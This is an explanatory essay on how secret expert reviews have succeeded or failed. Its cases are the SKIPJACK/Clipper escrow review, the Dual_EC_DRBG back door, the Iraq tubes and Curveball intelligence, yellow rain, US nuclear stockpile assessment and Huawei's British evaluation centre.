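
### SKIPJACK and the Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a chip, soon known as Clipper, that would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in. It used a secret NSA cipher called SKIPJACK. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government-appointed agents would each hold half of every chip's key, and officials with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves.

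Few people outside government wanted to rely on a cipher they could not see, so the president promised to let respected outside experts examine it. NIST invited eleven, and six declined, as Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*. The other five were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They had to obtain a security clearance and agree to report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked.

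Some of the reviewers were closer to the project than "outside experts" implies. AT&T was building a telephone device around the chip, and Maher kept working on it during the review. Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. Tuchman had worked on DES at IBM. These backgrounds made them better qualified but less likely to seem independent to someone who already distrusted the NSA.

NIST wrote to a campaign group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, that the experts were to satisfy themselves about the cipher "in order to encourage widespread acceptance of it in the marketplace". The group's lawyer, David Sobel (1993), quoted the letter in *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"*. NIST's legal argument was that the panel was not giving the government advice and so did not have to follow the open-meetings rules for advisory committees. NIST added that it had no records of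 the material the experts used, because they had done all their work at the NSA.

The review took just over five weeks. According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the panel met for three days in June and three in July, worked individually in between, and issued its report on 28 July. The reviewers wrote that an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's own would have taken many years of work, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. The NSA told them that dozens of its people had tried to break SKIPJACK, many for at least a year.

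The five reviewers also ran their own tests. They checked whether SKIPJACK's output looked random, studied its resistance to differential cryptanalysis, looked for keys that would make it weak, and compared it with ciphers that protected classified information. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who had studied DES as an outsider, suggested some of the tests. But the reviewers used an NSA computer, NSA staff helped with the programming, and SKIPJACK's designer helped with the comparison. Following the agency's methods for a few weeks, they would probably have missed any weakness the agency had overlooked.

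The panel reached three conclusions:

- Nobody was likely to break SKIPJACK by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years.
- There was "no significant risk" that anyone could break it by a shortcut.
- The government had to keep the cipher secret to protect law enforcement and national security, but publication would not make encrypted messages any easier to read.

The panel said that these conclusions covered only the cipher. The safety of a call also depended on the chips, the stored keys and the equipment the police would use, some of which was still being designed. The panel promised to cover all this in a final report. In a mailing-list post three years later, Bill Stewart (1996) was still waiting for it, though he said he might have missed it.

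### How the government used the SKIPJACK report

The government approved the whole escrow system in February 1994 without the final report, although nearly all the comments from industry and the public had opposed the system. Seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals had objected that details were missing, including who would hold the keys. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) replied, among other things, that independent experts had examined the algorithm. They had, but their examination did not show who would hold the keys.

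NIST also strengthened the claim about the cipher, turning the panel's "no significant risk" into a flat statement that there were "no trap doors or any known weaknesses in it". In NIST's press release, the panel's verdict on SKIPJACK appeared soon after the news that the commerce secretary had found the whole standard "technically sound", so a hurried reader could easily have thought that the panel had approved all of it.

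Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security sold competing encryption, complained before the report appeared that the reviewers would see only part of the system. He had a commercial interest, but the first serious flaw was outside the part the reviewers examined.

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the flaw in Clipper's escrow system in 1994. Blaze (2011) tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Most questions about Clipper were political or required access to classified information, so he studied how the chips stopped people from using SKIPJACK while evading the escrow, which he could investigate with the hardware alone. The NSA had given him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found.

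Before two chips could communicate, each had to send the other a 128-bit block containing its serial number, the encrypted key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum (a short code for detecting errors). The police would use this block to recover the key. The receiving chip wouldn't decrypt anything until it had a valid block, but it could test only the checksum, because checking the encrypted key required the other chip's secret. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks until a chip accepted one, then send that block instead of the real one. The call would have the full protection of SKIPJACK, and the police would recover nothing useful.

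NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* emphasised that Blaze's attack did not help anyone to eavesdrop. It also quoted his draft as saying that a 28-minute delay would be too long for a telephone call, and pointed out that criminals could use other encryption. These were reasonable points. But NIST then said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat police access. Four months earlier, it had justified the cipher's secrecy by saying it prevented anyone from making devices without the escrow feature and so frustrating wiretaps. Either the researchers had known about the weakness and NIST had not told the public, or they learned of it from Blaze and NIST claimed otherwise to save face.

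Maher and Blaze both worked for AT&T. Maher helped to reassure the public about the cipher, while Blaze embarrassed the company by breaking the system around it. Their different results probably had more to do with the questions they asked than with their employer. Blaze also had managers at Bell Laboratories who defended his right to publish. Two of the reviewers, Kent and Denning, later helped to write *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994), which warned that cryptography in one part of a system may provide no protection if other parts are weak.

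### Did the panel's conclusions hold?

The NSA declassified SKIPJACK on 24 June 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues released their first notes the next day in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). By 2 July they could break a version that lacked just three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits. They could do this in seconds on an ordinary computer.

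Biham, Biryukov and Shamir then developed a method that uses differences that can never occur. If decrypting with a trial key produces one of these differences, the key must be wrong. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005) uses this method to attack SKIPJACK with 31 of its 32 rounds. The attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, compared with 2⁸⁰ for trying every key, and requires more than two billion gigabytes of memory. It does not apply directly to the full cipher.

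The panel's second conclusion therefore held, although this attack came within one round of breaking the full cipher. The NSA may have known of similar methods and chosen 32 rounds for that reason, or it may have been lucky. The third conclusion also held, in that these researchers had the full design and still could not break all 32 rounds.

The first conclusion was weaker than it looked. SKIPJACK's key is 24 bits longer than that of DES. The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months, so after 24 halvings, or 36 years, trying every SKIPJACK key would cost what trying every DES key cost in 1993. This is reassuring only if trying every DES key was impractical in 1993, and their main evidence was that nobody had demonstrated such a search. Under the same assumption, a machine that searched all of SKIPJACK's keys as quickly as the machine built in 1998 searched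 all of DES's would cost about $2.5 million by 2029, which many companies and governments could afford. NIST stopped approving SKIPJACK for new encryption after 2010.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers. If an eavesdropper can predict the numbers, it doesn't matter how good the cipher is. In June 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG, which had already passed through other standards committees. It was far slower than the alternatives, and academics had found that its output was slightly biased.

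The generator uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number, called the state, that changes at each step. It multiplies the state by *Q* to produce its output and by *P* to produce the next state. Suppose for simplicity that the constants are ordinary numbers, with *Q* = 5 and *P* = 15, and that the state is 7. The output is 7 × 5 = 35, and the next state is 7 × 15 = 105. Someone who knows that *P* is three times *Q* can multiply the output by 3 to get the next state, 105, and can then predict everything the generator produces from then on.

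If someone multiplies 5 by a secret number and gets 15, anyone can find the secret by dividing. The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG are two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying a point is easy, but no one had published a practical way to work backwards. Whoever made the constants could choose either point, pick a secret multiplier and calculate the other point. Everyone else would see two points that looked unrelated. The generator also drops 16 bits from each output, but an eavesdropper who knows the multiplier can try all 65,536 possibilities and see which one fits the next output.

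Some multiplier connects any two such points, so what matters is whether anyone knows it. Designers usually reassure people by using a published procedure to derive the constants from something nobody could have manipulated. The NSA did not do this for the constants it supplied for Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* had come from. According to emails NIST released years later, a colleague who had worked on the draft replied that *Q* was in effect a public key made from a random private key, and that the NSA had rejected generating it differently. In 2005, two members of a standards committee that had discussed the generator applied for a patent that described how such constants could give someone secret access.

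In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the problem in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They made their own constants and showed that they could then predict the generator's output after seeing about 32 bytes of it. They said they were not accusing NIST or the NSA of deliberately putting in a back door. NIST kept the method. Its standard allowed users to generate their own constants, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones.

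The matter rested there until September 2013, when The New York Times, drawing on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and the following year it removed the generator from its recommendations. In December 2013, Reuters reported that RSA, the company Bidzos had spoken for in 1993, had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

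The NSA has never published the multiplier or admitted that it has one, so nobody has publicly proved that it could use the back door. Mathematicians may now be able to calculate the multiplier, if the 2026 reports of a weakness in 256-bit curves are right, but that would not show who knew it in 2006. However, if the NSA had made the constants innocently, it could have explained how, and it had strong reasons to do so after 2007. The memos and the unusual choice of constants make a deliberate back door by far the most likely explanation.

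The generator also exposed users to spying by parties other than the NSA. In 2015 Juniper Networks found that intruders had altered its firewall software, which used the same generator with different constants. Researchers established that the intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another, presumably one whose multiplier the intruders knew.

NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review what had happened. The committee recruited seven experts, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. In its July 2014 report, the committee concluded that NIST had depended too much on the NSA's expertise. It said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but needed enough cryptographers of its own to judge that advice and reject it when necessary. NIST had been in a similar position in 1993,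 when it recommended a cipher to the public while the NSA held all the records of the review.

### Scope, motive and time

| Claim | Who checked it before approval | What was secret | When outsiders could check | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DES tables are sound | IBM and the NSA | The design criteria | 1990–94 | Yes |
| The DES key is long enough | IBM, the NSA and outside scientists | Little of importance | Immediately | Probably for the period stated, but not for as long as people used it |
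| SKIPJACK resists shortcuts | The NSA and five cleared reviewers | The cipher | 1998 | Yes |
| The Clipper system is technically sound | The NSA and NIST | Much of the escrow method | 1994 | No |
| Dual_EC_DRBG is safe to use | The NSA, NIST and standards committees | The origin of the constants | 2007 for the danger | No |

The narrowest claims held up best. The people who examined the DES tables and SKIPJACK had a complete mathematical object and a specific question to answer. The claims about Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG depended on matters the public reviewers had not examined or could not establish, such as how the Clipper chips enforced escrow and where two constants in Dual_EC_DRBG came from.

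The NSA's motives also fit the results fairly well. The strong tables and short key in DES would suit an agency that both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, because only an organisation with a large budget could break the cipher. With Clipper, the government openly had access to the keys, so a hidden trap door would have been unnecessary, as NIST argued at the time. With Dual_EC_DRBG, it had no such access, and a secret weakness would have been valuable. Someone who asked whether the NSA would gain from a hidden flaw might have made better predictions than someone who looked only at its competence, which was never really in doubt.

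Early publication helped only when someone acted on it. About a year after NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, Shumow and Ferguson showed that a back door was possible. Outsiders had waited much longer to inspect SKIPJACK. But NIST continued to recommend Dual_EC_DRBG for another six years, until a leak persuaded it that the possibility of a back door was reason enough to stop.

### What three cases can prove

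We can't infer from these cases how often secret reviews are right. Suppose we count one verdict per case, scoring the DES tables and SKIPJACK as successes and Dual_EC_DRBG as a failure. Even if these three were a random sample, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 9% to 99%. Counting the DES key or the Clipper system instead would change the score but not make it much more informative.

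The three cases are famous because people argued about them and the secrets came out, so they are not a random sample. A back door that the NSA hid more successfully would not be on the list, and neither would sound reviews that nobody had reason to question. All three cases also involve the NSA, so readers may learn more from them about that agency than about secret reviews in general.

These cases also all involve officials saying that encryption was safe, so they are a weaker guide to warnings that it is not, such as the NSA's in 2026. A fairer test would take everything the NSA had certified or warned about by some past date, a list only the NSA could draw up, and count how many of those judgements held.

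## What went wrong with secret technical evidence about weapons?

Officials can also be wrong when they warn of a danger. In 2002 the US government said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and in 1981 it said that Soviet-backed forces were spraying poison over villages in Southeast Asia. Both accusations relied on technical evidence that few people could see at the time. Inquiries and freedom-of-information requests have since made much of it public.

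### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. They had samples to examine after a shipment was seized overseas. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that bombs need. The Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, thought they were casings for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

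The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a secret technical note, gave several reasons to think the new tubes were for rockets rather than centrifuges. Iraq had declared in 1996 that it had more than 65,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, which it used for a rocket called the Nasser-81. Iraqi buyers had tested the new tubes under pressure, as rocket engineers do, whereas centrifuge builders would want to spin them. The tubes also had an anodised coating, which is standard on rockets but causes problems in centrifuges.

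The fullest account of the dispute is the 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. At the CIA's request, Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined whether the tubes could be used to enrich uranium. They could, but a centrifuge made from one would do only a fifth to a quarter of the work of a prototype Iraq had built before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run that many.

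The CIA responded that Iraq might settle for a centrifuge it could build instead of the best design, and that two old designs used aluminium rotors with dimensions roughly similar to the tubes'. The Energy Department replied that one of these designs had never worked beyond a pilot plant and that the tubes' walls were too thick for the other. Readers could not check the second point, because the maximum wall thickness was still classified in 2005.

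All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many CIA analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. But it would have been evidence only if the tubes suited centrifuges better than rockets, and they exactly matched a rocket Iraq already had.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no sign of a centrifuge programme after 1991 and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. It also found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy very precise ones abroad. The group attributed this to engineers who had tightened the specifications because they were afraid of being blamed for inaccurate rockets. The CIA was wrong about the tubes, but it had some reason to be puzzled by their precision.

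### Who had the relevant expertise?

The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, thought the tubes were poor material for rockets and doubted that they were meant for that use. The nuclear specialists doubted that they were for centrifuges. A senior official who heard both views had to resolve a conflict between qualified people.

But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser-81. The Energy Department had circulated them in an August 2001 report, which the analysts said they never received. They thought the tubes' walls were too thick for a rocket, though Iraq's own rockets had walls of the same thickness. Like the blindfolded speaker in Goldman's example, they had the right expertise but lacked the information they needed. Their opinion made the CIA more confident in its mistaken view.

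The CIA could have caught the mistake. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. In early September 2002 the agency refused, on the grounds that it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The CIA paid contractors to spin-test the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy. In January 2003 the contractors first seemed to find the tubes too weak, then issued a correction after the CIA objected to their method. The Energy Department didn't accept the correction. Even a flawless test would have shown only that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, which wasn't the main point in dispute.

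Nobody formally overruled the Energy Department's specialists, but their department was outvoted four to two when the agencies met to settle their joint position. The NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, while the State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department. Only the Energy Department had its own nuclear laboratories. The State Department's vote wasn't fully independent. Its bureau added observations about how Iraq was buying the tubes, but wrote that it accepted the Energy Department's technical judgement.

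The Energy Department also weakened its own objection. It agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing other purchases, activity among Iraqi scientists, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The WMD Commission called this position flawed because the other evidence was thin. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. The analyst also said that nobody had put political pressure on the department, and the commission found no such pressure on analysts at any agency.

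### From the estimate to the vote

The agencies' joint judgement appeared in October 2002 in a classified National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Most agencies believed that the tubes and some other purchases were "compelling evidence" that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for weapons. The Energy Department's objection followed in brackets. The State Department explained in two paragraphs why it found the case for a revived programme inadequate.

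The CIA released a public version the same month. It included the view of some specialists that the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not name their agencies or give their reasons, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts. *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised a pattern of such changes. For example, the classified estimate prefaced its figure for Iraq's chemical weapons with the words "we have little specific information", which the public version left out. An appendix published by the Australian Parliament marks the words missing from the main judgements.

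PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* explains that members of Congress could read the full 92-page intelligence estimate on Iraq only at a secure location. Few of them read it. The Washington Post counted six senators from sign-in logs, but the committee later told reporters that no record existed, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. Another count put the number at 22. Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org suspected that this figure was inflated, since few senators would want to admit they hadn't read the estimate. The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23 and the House by 296 to 133, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data*.

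Both dissents were in the summary, so a senator could find the disagreement without understanding centrifuges or reading all 92 pages. Bob Graham, who had demanded the estimate, noticed what he called "vigorous dissents" and voted against the war. Jay Rockefeller also read it before the vote but supported the war, so wider reading might not have changed the result.

International inspectors, working outside the US agencies, reached the right answer before the invasion. They returned to Iraq in the autumn of 2002 and concluded that the tubes were for rockets, and their director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in March 2003 that he had no evidence of any other purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the Senate committee agreed in 2004 that the information available to the agencies had pointed to rockets. In August 2003 the CIA's director, George Tenet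 (2003), still stood by the estimate. He said that the agencies encouraged dissent and reflected it, which was a fair description of the classified estimate but not of the public one.

### One informant, almost 100 reports

The estimate also expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, based largely on reports of mobile factories for making them. Nearly all of those reports came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to give the Americans direct access. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports.

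A hundred reports from one person are only as reliable as that person, but they seem more reliable to a busy reader. The WMD Commission found that frequent items in the president's daily intelligence briefing gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Some officials had serious doubts about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove weak claims from the speech.

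The story that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger also came mainly from one foreign service, which sent the CIA three reports. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be fake. CIA analysts didn't obtain copies for months, and meanwhile they answered senior officials' questions without mentioning the doubts. When international inspectors received the documents, they immediately recognized them as forgeries. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, an error that anyone with access to the papers could have found by checking a calendar.

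### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos, most of them from the Hmong minority, had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain. The government said the substance contained trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds.

In *Yellow Rain*, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) used declassified documents to show that Haig's evidence was a single unconfirmed analysis of a leaf and stem from Cambodia. When the State Department asked army medical intelligence to prepare the result for release, analysts there thought the request "ill-advised" because nobody had repeated the test. They complied after being told that the news would come out anyway.

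A laboratory at the University of Minnesota produced nearly all the positive results for trichothecene toxins. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that the laboratory had spent years working with much larger quantities of these toxins, so traces there could have contaminated the samples. The laboratory's strongest result was 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2 in a yellow powder from Laos. A US Army laboratory and Britain's Porton Down each tested part of the same sample with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and found none. The army laboratory also found no trichothecenes in any of 251 environmental samples, and British, French and Swedish government laboratories found none in the samples they tested.

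Defenders of the charge said the toxins had decayed before the other laboratories looked for them. But pure T-2 is stable, and Meselson and Robinson knew of no experiment showing that it would decay in such samples under the storage conditions. T-2 does disappear quickly from the body. In monkeys, a blood test for its breakdown product was useful for only about six hours after exposure, while refugees typically gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks. So an attack would not easily explain the Minnesota laboratory's positive blood tests, even if the laboratory made no mistakes.

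In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put some yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Other laboratories found the same, in at least 100 samples altogether. US officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to help the poison stay in the lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. She also found that the mixture varied between spots on the same leaf, which would be strange in a factory product.

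Thomas Seeley, who studied wild honeybees, realised that the yellow spots were bee droppings. In Thailand in March 1984, Seeley, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the Thai bee specialist Pongthep Akratanakul watched bees cover an acre or more with such spots within minutes. The bees were flying almost too high to see. Some refugees who saw bee droppings on leaves identified them as the poison.

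A joint team from the State and Defense Departments then re-interviewed witnesses in Thailand. One man who had described seeing an attack now said he had only heard about it. In November 1985 the team reported that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government didn't publish the finding, and it never withdrew its accusation. In 1987 it told Congress again that the Soviet Union had been involved in making, supplying and using these toxins.

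### What remains disputed about yellow rain

In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), Katz and Singer defended the accusation after studying 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They thought the evidence strongly supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons had been used, but did not prove it. Katz was a consultant to the State Department, but the two put the documents online so that critics could check their reasoning.

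They noted that victims in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan reported similar symptoms, and that nobody knew of such bee flights in Afghanistan. Some samples with toxins contained no pollen. Chester Mirocha, who ran the Minnesota tests, also said in The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* that the leaves with toxins had no yellow spots. This argument doesn't apply to the laboratory's strongest result, though, because that powder was full of pollen.

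Much of the disagreement is about which interviews to trust. Katz and Singer preferred those from before 1983, because they thought refugees later learned that claiming to be victims had advantages. Meselson and Robinson preferred the later ones, because early interviewers asked leading questions and spoke mainly to people who said they had seen attacks. Katz and Singer also found that more than 60% of the reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flights. But the joint team had met three families from one village who could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. In a war zone, many dates would also match a battle or a flight by chance.

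The two sides even disagree about the control samples, which came from people who had not reported an attack. Katz and Singer say that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every control was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military report in which 24 of 146 controls were positive. Both groups are listed as having 146 people, which suggests that somebody may have mislabelled one of them. If the controls were positive that often, a positive test was poor evidence of an attack. Meselson and Robinson proposed an independent audit of the original laboratory records, which could settle the question.

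The bee explanation accounts for the yellow samples very well, but it can't show that nobody used a chemical weapon anywhere in Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan. Meselson and Robinson concluded that nobody used any in Laos or Cambodia except riot-control agents such as tear gas. This negative conclusion is less certain than their case against the evidence Haig presented.

### Weak evidence, lost dissent and double counting

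These cases involved three different faults, in different combinations:

| Claim | Was the evidence weak? | What happened to dissent? | Was one source counted repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges | The agencies had good evidence and misread it | It was in the classified estimate but lost its names and reasons in public | Partly, since the CIA leaned on one army office about rockets |
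| Iraq had mobile weapons factories | Yes, an informant nobody had properly vetted | Doubts did not reach Powell | Yes, in almost 100 reports |
| Iraq sought uranium from Niger | Yes, forged documents | The CIA left the State Department's doubts out of later answers | Yes, in three reports from one service |
| Yellow rain was a toxin weapon | Yes, mostly one laboratory's results | Analysts' doubts did not stop the announcement, and the field team's stayed secret | Largely, since the same witnesses supplied the stories, symptoms and many samples |

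Each fault needs a different remedy. A second laboratory would have been very useful in 1981 but would have helped little with the tubes, because the Energy Department had already analyzed them. Naming the dissenters would have helped with the tubes but less with Curveball, because readers first needed to know that the hundred reports came from one man.

### Are these just selected failures?

Governments appoint commissions to study disasters, not estimates that proved right, so, as with the encryption cases, we can't infer how often secret evidence is wrong. The Iraq estimate was right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. The agencies have also underestimated Iraq's weapons programs. In 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than they believed.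 Analysts who remembered this had some reason to distrust reassuring evidence in 2002.

In the tubes case, cleared specialists also got a technical question right in secret. Michael Levi's *Technical Difficulties* (2004) singled out the Energy Department as the bright spot in the Senate committee's account.

But according to the Arms Control Association, the commission acknowledged that US intelligence was not much better on the weapons programmes of countries such as North Korea and Iran than on Iraq's. And the CIA had no good excuse for declining to look up the dimensions of an Italian rocket, even if such failures are rare.

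### What the inquiries changed

In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies and ensure that their analysis was objective and considered alternatives. Much of the pressure for this law came from the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2005 President George W. Bush accepted nearly all of the WMD Commission's 74 recommendations.

The new director's office issued written standards for analysts in 2007 and revised them in 2015. These standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions. A companion directive on sourcing calls for a short description of anything that affects a source's credibility. In Curveball's case, readers could have learned from such a description that the agencies had no direct access to him.

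The 2015 version also gives numerical meanings to words about likelihood, such as a 55–80% chance for "probably". Analysts may not put a likelihood in the same sentence as a confidence level, which describes how good the evidence is. They must also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

In December 2007, the government published the main judgements of a new intelligence estimate on Iran, with an explanation of what the agencies meant by high, moderate and low confidence. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The government also disclosed that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which prepares such estimates, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. In 2002, the public had learned only that "some" specialists disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's aluminium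 tubes, not which agencies they worked for.

The standards can't make legislators read classified evidence in a secure room. They also probably don't apply to technical guidance such as the NSA's encryption warning of December 2026, because they cover intelligence analysis.

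## Which arrangements make a closed group of reviewers more reliable?

The intelligence standards govern how analysts write up their conclusions. Governments and companies have also tried to control who checks secret conclusions and what the checkers may say. For example, rival laboratories review America's nuclear weapons, Huawei paid cleared staff in Britain to look for flaws in its own equipment, cleared lawyers argue about secret evidence in court, and METR examined Anthropic's internal data.

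### Nuclear weapons and rival laboratories

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, so the president depends on a few specialists to say whether the ageing stockpile would still work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. Each year the directors of these three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, who is responsible for targeting, assess the safety, reliability and performance of each type of weapon. GAO notes that they prepare their reports individually, so no committee can merge their opinions. Congress required this process by law in the defence act for 2003.

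The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* provides for two kinds of review team. Each warhead has a lead laboratory, and the government may ask experts from the other design laboratory to form a "dual validation team", which does its own calculations and experiments. This team must have access to all the data from past underground tests and from inspections of stored weapons. Each laboratory director must also appoint a "red team" to attack the assessment, and it must include experts from both of the other laboratories. The director must then summarise both teams' findings, say whether an underground test is necessary to settle any problem, and identify anything that made the weapons hard to judge.

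The directors and the commander send their reports to the secretaries of energy and defence by 1 December. The secretaries must pass them to the president "without change" by 1 February, although they can add comments. The president has until 15 March to forward everything to Congress. If the president misses that deadline, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by 31 March.

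These rules would have prevented some of what happened to the dissents on Iraq, when the public estimate left out who had dissented in the classified one and why. But they protect the director's report, not the red team's. The director needs to include only a "concise summary" of the red team's findings and a discussion of them, so a strong objection could be softened before the rules apply.

The rival laboratories are also only partly independent of each other. The NNSA pays for all three, and Congress allows dual validation teams but doesn't require them. Both design laboratories also rely on the same old test explosions, since there are no new ones. If a test in the 1980s gave a misleading result, two teams could calculate separately and still make the same mistake. Hiring reviewers from elsewhere would be difficult, because the work depends on what GAO (2026) called unique facilities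 and a highly skilled workforce.

It is hard to say whether the laboratory directors would benefit more from reporting a problem or from reporting none. According to the GAO report *Nuclear Weapons*, they use the results of a large research programme to certify that underground testing need not resume. A director who asked for a test would be admitting that the programme had fallen short. But a laboratory that finds a problem can expect money to fix it.

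The public learns very little. GAO has published counts, by category, of "exceptions and limitations", which are ways in which a weapon falls short of its requirements or comes with restrictions. They total 90, including 30 that concern safety. Officials told GAO that none was serious enough to remove a weapon from the stockpile, but readers have to take their word for it. No one can fully check the directors' record either, because although engineers can test components and fly unarmed weapons, nobody has set off a complete weapon in more than 30 years.

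### The centre that Huawei paid for

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone networks. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire under an agreement with the British government. The staff were Huawei employees with high-level British security clearances. They studied Huawei's products and source code, which the company would not have shown to the public, and reported their findings to the government, the network operators and Huawei itself.

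Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was more or less policing itself through its UK security evaluation centre. The government kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments. It also set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the network operators. Each year outside auditors checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

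In its first three reports the board was satisfied that the centre had dealt with the risks to national security. In July 2018 it said that it could give "only limited assurance", partly because the centre could not show that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Other software turns source code into the files that a machine runs. If the same source code doesn't reliably produce the same files, reviewers can spend years inspecting code that differs from the code in use. The board also worried about another supplier's old operating system that would soon stop receiving security updates.

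The March 2019 report was harsher. The board said that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems from the year before and the centre had found more. For example, the software for one kind of mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. When a library has a flaw, engineers have to repair every copy. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but the board had seen nothing yet to make it confident that this would work. It added that the NCSC, part of GCHQ, did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference.

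This last judgement matters because many people wanted to know whether Huawei had built in a back door. The centre could much more easily find bad engineering than show that millions of lines of untidy code contained no back door.

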